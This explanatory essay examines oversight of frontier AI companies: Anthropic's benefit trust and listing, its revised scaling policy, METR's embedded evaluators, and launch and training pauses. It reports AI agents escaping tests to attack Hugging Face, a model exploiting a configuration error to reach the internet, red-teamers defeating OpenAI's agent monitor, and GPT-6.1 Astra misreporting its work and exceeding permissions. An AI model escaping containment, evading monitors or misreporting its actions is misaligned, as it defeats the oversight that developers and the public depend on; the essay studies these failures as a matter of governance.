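Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company also issued a special class of shares, Class T, to a trust. These shares let the trust elect directors and remove those it has elected. The number it can elect rose in stages and is now four of seven.

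Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could make the trustees less independent.

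The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a product themselves. To remove him, they would first have to replace directors who supported him, and the new majority would then have to vote him out. Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The trust has used its power to elect directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. There is no public case of it removing a director or opposing management. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the company's leaders, but outsiders can't tell how often the leaders take the advice.

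A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, drew attention to the clause that allows this. The lawyers who described the trust for the Harvard forum call the clause a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The essay points out that the lawyers also say the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. Both rules protect investors if trustees misuse their position. But the essay's criticism is reasonable, because the trust is meant to restrain the company when restraint is expensive, which is when shareholders would be most tempted to use the clause.

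### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most in any listing. The trust kept its four board seats. The seven co-founders received a single new Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

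This makes it much harder for outside investors to abolish the trust, because they hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote and cannot form a majority without the founders. If changing the trust took two-thirds of the general vote, for example, the founders would need only another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the votes they don't control through the special share. Anthropic's prospectus seems to require agreement from several parties, so changing the trust may be harder than this example suggests. Still, the trust now depends much more on the founders' goodwill than on the investors'.

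The founders also have more reason than the trustees to care about the share price. Each owns about 243 million ordinary shares, counting some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. The pledge gives them a charitable reason to care about the price as well as a selfish one.

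Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust exists to keep the board independent of management, but its control of the board lets management help pick the other directors.

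The listing may have made the mission easier to enforce in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its purpose properly. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares, which at Anthropic's offer price would have cost about $22 billion. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares. A campaign group could afford that. It would probably lose, because courts seldom overrule directors who have considered a question honestly, but a lawsuit can force the company to disclose documents.

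According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or give up business opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company holds back a model, but doesn't oblige the company to do so.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic sets its own rules for dangerous models in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, promised that if a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause until they were. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

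Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and ability to study the newest models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Defenders can say that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would have broken under pressure.

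Critics answer that the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. If three laboratories each adopt the new rule, and each believes that at least one of the others is only a month behind, none will pause, even if all three think the next model is too dangerous to build. The company also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

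The rewrite is the best test so far of what the trust does. Anthropic's rules let the board change the policy after consulting the trustees, so the company did not have to break any rule. The trustees did not publicly object or replace any directors. They may have found the argument about competitors convincing, as many people who worry about AI do. But if they disagreed, the structure only let them raise it privately or replace directors.

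On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and said Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds closer to the 2023 policy than to the rewrite, since he made no exception for competitors who are close behind. But it is a chief executive's statement, which he can go back on more easily than the company could change a policy.

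### Evaluators inside the companies

Boards and trustees learn about a company mostly from its managers, and outside evaluators could be a second source. METR's access at Anthropic, for example, has grown. In 2025 METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. It saw drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to withhold, and commented on whether withholding them was reasonable. For a later review, it saw five withheld passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

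That updated review, from May 2026, covered Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. So an evaluator can get a company to alter its published case for safety, but this doesn't show that it can get the company to change the model or the launch date.

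In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company with its laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's internal design. METR may tell the public that it removed something and whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, an evaluator that studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

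The exception for architecture may be the most important limit. Some new designs could let models do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, so whether a company is building such a model is a safety question as well as a trade secret. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told employees not to share architectures with METR at all because it considered the risk of leaks high. If that is true, METR cannot always know what information it lacks.

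Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They will spend much of their time reading. A legal difference matters more than the headcount. A bank cannot send its inspectors away, and their agency can order it to change, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

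OpenAI has been more restrictive. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it let METR conduct a limited inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a researcher on the project, feared that METR would see too little. OpenAI also ran a pilot in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. It said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

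Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers that autumn after investigating their contacts with an outside researcher. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The company's November programme of embedded assessors also appears to limit staff interviews.

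Few people are qualified to oversee or evaluate AI companies, so those who do are likely to know one another. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and METR began as part of the research centre he founded. He now helps to oversee OpenAI, where METR has worked as an evaluator. Nothing suggests that these ties have corrupted anyone's judgement, but if these people share a blind spot, they may miss the same danger in several supposedly separate checks.

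### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses its members | Who can end their role | What it sees | What it can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | sitting directors | sitting directors | what management told it | dismiss the chief executive | once, and reversed within days |
| OpenAI Foundation board, since 2025 | sitting directors | sitting directors | nearly everything the business's board sees, as most members sit on both | appoint and remove all the business's directors | appointments only |
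| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation board | Foundation board | company reports on safety tests and practices | halt a release | no public case |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic at first, now the trustees | the trustees; shareholders can change the trust itself | mostly what the company shares | elect and remove four of seven directors | elections only |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic | most internal systems, but not some architecture details | publish without approval | reviews of the company's risk reports |
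| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI chose both | OpenAI | one monitoring system, for three weeks | publish after redactions | found weaknesses in the system |

The bodies with legal power get much of their information from the managers they oversee, while METR's staff can examine models themselves but have no power over a launch. If METR published evidence that a model was unsafe, Anthropic's trustees could act on it without relying on Amodei's account, and they would find it harder to say they hadn't known.

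### When staff, investors and suppliers can leave

If Anthropic's trustees replaced all four of their directors and the new board dismissed Amodei by four votes to three, the trustees would be within their legal rights, as OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But the founders could resign together, much as they left OpenAI as a group to start Anthropic. Employees could follow them to a new company or a rival. They would also be watching the price of their shares, much as OpenAI's staff worried about their share sale in 2023.

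The option to sell their shares gives investors less power over a company than it seems. A shareholder who sells Anthropic's stock sells it to somebody else, and the company keeps the money it raised. Investors have the most influence when a company needs more money. OpenAI's investors changed its structure by attaching conditions to further funding.

Anthropic will probably need to raise more money to meet its commitments to suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts those commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing and a share sale to six technology companies, several of them its suppliers, raised roughly another $105 billion.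 Together, these funds would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the total.

A board or trust could hold back one model for a few months without ruining Anthropic. Stopping for several years would be much riskier, because the company would have to renegotiate its contracts with suppliers or find the money elsewhere. Being unable to leave those contracts is a greater danger here than losing the suppliers.

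Staff can also support a safety body by threatening to leave. In the summer of 2026, employees of several large AI developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. If OpenAI's management overrode its safety committee, some of them might resign, and they would be hard to replace. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, but the directors had told them almost nothing about what he had done wrong. No directors or trustees have yet publicly asked staff to support a short delay based on an outside evaluator's findings, but that would ask much less of employees than the board did in 2023 and give them a better explanation.

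## Whether safety staff can stop a launch, a training run or a sale

No board, trust or committee at OpenAI or Anthropic has publicly halted a model. But in 2026 both companies paused some training, OpenAI abandoned a launch shortly before its planned date, and Anthropic lost military business because it would not drop two restrictions.

Decisions about whether to stop a launch, a training run or a sale are better evidence of what safety staff can do than the size of their team or its place on an organisation chart. To interpret such a decision, an outsider needs to know who objected, who decided, what it cost the company and whether harm had already occurred. Companies rarely say who objected or who decided.

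### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down the news feed. In November the *New York Times* reported that users in the test saw fewer of these posts but also opened Facebook less often.

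An internal Facebook summary described the first results as good except for the fall in visits, which had led the team to "try a different approach". The staff then tried demoting such posts less strongly. More of them stayed in people's feeds, but the number of visits did not fall, and Facebook adopted this version.

As far as the public record shows, no executive had to overrule the team, because it redesigned its own proposal to protect a number it knew mattered to the company. Facebook had about 1.8 billion daily users, so if each opened it only once a day, a fall of 0.1 per cent would have meant 1.8 million fewer visits every day. Even a small effect would have looked like a large loss, though users themselves judged that the harm was already happening.

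Staff had more influence in a crisis. After the US election that November, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed to an emergency change that gave more prominence to publishers the company rated as reliable. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive said Facebook had never planned to make such measures permanent.

### Sales and features that Microsoft gave up

Eric Horvitz, who helped to lead Microsoft's ethics committee, Aether, said in April 2018 that because of the committee's advice, "significant sales have been cut off." He said Microsoft had restricted what customers could do under other contracts, for example by ruling out face recognition. A year later, Brad Smith, the company's president, gave two examples of sales it had refused. A California police force had wanted to scan the face of everybody its officers stopped, and Microsoft refused because the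 software made more mistakes with women and minorities. It had also refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House did not consider free.

If these accounts are accurate, Microsoft gave up money before anyone was harmed, which defenders of insiders say can happen. But Aether could only advise. The accounts also come from senior people at the company, who named no customers or sums, so it is unclear what "significant" meant.

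In June 2022 Microsoft also withdrew software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. It closed the feature to new customers at once and to existing ones a year later. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts did not agree on what emotions were or whether expressions revealed them reliably across different groups of people. The company published a revised Responsible AI Standard the same day, which gave Crampton's office a written rule to cite. But academics had been raising the same objection for years while Microsoft sold the feature. Microsoft never said how much revenue it lost, and the amount was probably small.

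### Google holds back one chatbot and releases another

Google's caution about chatbots cost it much more. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT and wanted the public to try it. Executives refused, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers left in 2021 to found a startup, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology and bring Shazeer back.

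By March 2023, ChatGPT had made Google's leaders anxious to release their chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg reported that Google's reviewers judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. One employee had written, "please do not launch". Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

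Google had reviewers on both occasions, and executives made the decision both times. The main difference was that a competitor had a popular product by 2023. Reviewers have less authority than they appear to if executives listen to them only when the company is not under competitive pressure. However, the executives could also argue that by 2023 ChatGPT had shown the public how such systems fail.

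### GPT-4 in India and the haste over GPT-4o

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was meant to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had. In *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

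In this case, nobody gave safety staff the chance to argue. This is policy–practice decoupling, in which a rule exists and people ignore it. The joint board did not stop the wider release of Bing's chatbot in 2023 either.

OpenAI did follow its procedure for GPT-4o in May 2024, but very quickly. The *Washington Post* reported that leaders had set the launch date, that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the schedule was tight but left enough time to complete the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The haste may have done no harm, since no catastrophe followed. But if the tests had found a serious fault,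 staff would have had to report it within days of the launch, when the company had already planned the party.

In April 2025, OpenAI's leaders released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning from some expert testers, who felt that it behaved slightly oddly. Numerical tests and trials with users had looked good. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then promised to treat such problems of behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the numerical results looked good.

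### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's first pauses of 2026 followed the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from a test. The company stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then gradually let the work resume under tighter security. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development for security reasons.

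A larger step became public on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while the company checked the models' behaviour and its own safeguards in smaller runs. The new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to research. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

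The same announcement described a rule that may matter more than the pause. When monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the clearest public example of an AI laboratory letting people below its top executives stop work. The rule also reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to prove that a product needed changing. However, it covers training and testing, not launches, and one of the three teams that decide is the research team, which wants the run to finish.

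OpenAI launched Astra in early September, after rating it Critical. Its safety framework did not forbid this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework tells the company to delay a model that poses an unacceptable risk or add safeguards until the risk is lower. Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra had found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them in an attack. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a group of testers and planned to widen access to people who defend computer systems. It trained the public version to refuse more requests. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

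Altman had wanted a general release. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra's hacking ability meant OpenAI needed "a little longer", though he hoped not too long. The outcome looks like a compromise in which the commercial side got a launch within a month and the safety side kept the most dangerous functions out of it. This is an inference from the result, because OpenAI has not described the discussion.

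In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. They found previously unknown flaws in the software, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

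David Robinson, who wrote safety reports at OpenAI and left that autumn, thought the company was still moving too fast. In an essay quoted by Mint, he wrote that it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both claims can be true, because a company may pause after a failed test and still give its staff too little time for testing.

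### The abandoned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

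Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly within its permissions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up but worse at keeping within its permissions.

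This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that safety staff can stop a launch. The head of safety systems gave the reasons publicly, the problem showed up in internal tests, and the model had not harmed any outside users. The timing was also bad for OpenAI, which has often presented new products at the conference.

The cost was still limited, because the company could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. The safety faults also made the product worse, because a business that pays for an AI agent doesn't want it to lie about its work or exceed its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

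### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic has held back models and training at least twice. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the market Anthropic might have entered first. No incident or regulator had pressed Anthropic to wait. However, the company was small and had no product division to overrule, and its founders made the decision themselves.

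Fiegerman notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted, within two weeks in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken into other institutions' systems during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks. It had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were not ready, so this pause was a choice rather than a requirement.

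### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive refusal concerned a sale to the US Defense Department. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy.

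At first, Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The government's response went much further, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions in business and reputation.

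The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Does the government need to show a bad motive? | yes | no |
| Why the government acted | to punish Anthropic's public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
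| Result | Anthropic won four of its five claims | the Pentagon won by two votes to one |

The rulings disagree about why the government acted, but otherwise conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals judges accepted that the law in the California case required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the California order still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) still described the outcome as open.

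The appeals court's reasoning makes such refusals riskier for other companies. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the judges relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would not cooperate during active operations. The court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but still ruled against it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A safety leader who asks for a similar restriction elsewhere can now expect colleagues to raise this case.

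Anthropic accepted a large risk to prevent harm that, as far as anyone knows, Claude had not yet caused. Public pressure can't easily explain the decision, since the heaviest pressure came from the government and pushed the other way. The reassurance view can't easily explain it either. A sceptic can answer that a public stand on principle attracts customers and recruits, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November did set a record, but nobody at the company could have counted on that in February.

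Anthropic's refusal was narrow. The company was willing to sell Claude to the military for almost everything else, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that in March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Google, which had deleted its own weapons pledge, agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. Because the military could turn to another supplier, the refusal may have changed who provides the technology more than what the military does with it.

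The dispute is also poor evidence about safety staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused to back down, and outsiders don't know whether employees persuaded him, merely agreed with him or had no part in it. The dispute does show that a company can act on its mission, even when doing so seriously harms it, if the person in charge wants it to.

### Whether staff or outside pressure caused the restraint

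What OpenAI gave up in 2026 is evidence against the idea that safety work at these companies is only for show. Its two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and its extra monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues. A company that wanted only good publicity could have got it by giving up less. But some of OpenAI's caution was self-protection. It was preparing for a stock market listing, and an agent that attacks other firms exposes its maker to lawsuits, so a purely commercial company might have paused too. Facebook's choice in 2020 was different because the public bore the harm and the company would have borne the cost of preventing it, and Facebook put the commercial measure first.

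Most of the pauses also came after incidents. By August OpenAI faced questions from members of Congress, and Britain's regulator was monitoring the problem, according to The Next Web. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) points out that OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August followed a Reuters report that more of the company's agents had escaped. This fits the view that results depend on authority, because safety staff without the final say get more of what they ask for when a crisis temporarily gives them more authority. It also resembles Microsoft's security effort in 2002, which followed a run of computer worms.

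The attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI bad publicity, but it also showed that the company's containment did not work. A company that cared only about safety would have stopped to repair it even if no journalist had noticed, so the order of events can't show whether OpenAI was responding to the evidence or to the embarrassment. The September pause gives a small clue. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, and the press reported it later that week. If the dates are right, publicity about that incident did not cause the pause, although the attention since July may have made OpenAI more cautious in general.

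OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the same summer, though the decision did not depend on harm by that model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* places the decision among the earlier breaches and the industry's calls to slow down. GPT-4o's hurried launch in 2024 is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would have dropped the model in a year without such events, but the models of 2026 are far more dangerous, so the company might have become more careful anyway.

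OpenAI has not said who made these decisions, including the decision to slow Astra soon after the disputed changes to its Preparedness team. Jain's explanation of the September decision shows that the head of safety systems supported it, but not whether Jain could have stopped the launch if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated internal documents would help most in establishing whether safety staff could stop work on their own authority. If OpenAI's safety staff asked for a training pause in June and got it only in August, after the attack, then they lacked the authority to get one without outside events. If they first asked in August and got it the same week, the incident may have persuaded both staff and executives. The date of OpenAI's standard for honesty and permissions also matters. If OpenAI wrote it before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, that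 would show that a rule stopped the launch, but if executives raised the standard during the summer, that would suggest that the incidents led to the decision.

A company could also count how often its leaders accept advice to stop. Suppose safety staff at a laboratory ask for 30 delays over two years, 20 in quiet months and 10 in the months after a public incident. If the leaders grant 4 of the 20 and 8 of the 10, the staff succeed 20 per cent of the time in quiet months and 80 per cent after an incident, so they depend heavily on outside pressure. If the leaders instead grant 15 of the 20, the rate in quiet months is 75 per cent, and the staff hardly need outside pressure. Newspaper reports probably wouldn't show the difference, because they would cover the same eight delays in both cases.

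Such a count could mislead in two ways. Staff who expect to lose may not ask in quiet months, which makes their success rate look better than it is. Their requests may also be more urgent after an incident, so leaders would be right to grant more of them. To check for either problem, someone would have to read the requests, including those that staff drafted and never sent.

The Next Web proposes a simpler test, whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. That tests openness, but a company that wants to reassure the public would announce its pauses too. A delay that no outsider had demanded, and that became public only later through an evaluator or a court case, would be stronger evidence that safety staff had the power to cause it. Another useful test is whether, once attention fades, anyone uses the 30-minute rule to stop an expensive run over an alert that turns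 out to be false, and still has the right to stop the next one.

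## What happens to staff who object or resign

Safety staff who lack the authority to stop something can argue against it or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses *voice* and *exit* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers, employees and citizens react when an organisation gets worse. Staff can leave without anyone's permission, but unless they explain why, managers learn only that they have gone. Staff who object tell managers what is wrong, but managers can ignore or punish them.

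Hirschman thought that leaving and complaining affected each other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave, so complaints are most effective when they come from people who can leave but haven't yet. But the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, tend to leave first.

Hirschman also saw that people can't escape the effects of an organisation by leaving it if its output affects everybody. A customer who gives up a bad brand of car is rid of it, but a researcher who thinks her employer's models could cause a catastrophe is in as much danger after she resigns as before. Hirschman argued that the real alternative to staying, for someone in that position, is to fight the organisation from outside.

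### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It argued that the models used a lot of energy, picked up prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and wrote so fluently that readers could wrongly believe the models understood what they were writing. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

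Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. On 2 December Google replied that it would not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the email to the list. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it for approval a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers had often approved papers at such short notice.

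Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way her departure had made some staff doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. Mitchell used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

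On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced the results of its review, which included new procedures for handling the departure of senior staff and for approving research. The objectors had therefore changed some of the company's procedures, but not its plans for language models, which kept getting bigger. The paper came out in March 2021, and far more people read it than would have if Google had approved it. That May, just after removing both of the team's leaders, Google said it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200.

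### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, had been trying to keep AI systems' written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, readable to people. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged developers to preserve this readability. In the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, workers at several companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down less.

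Balesni wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. By their account, they mostly used channels the company had approved.

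On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of the month.

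| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | the way he communicated with METR | talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | he never shared confidential information |
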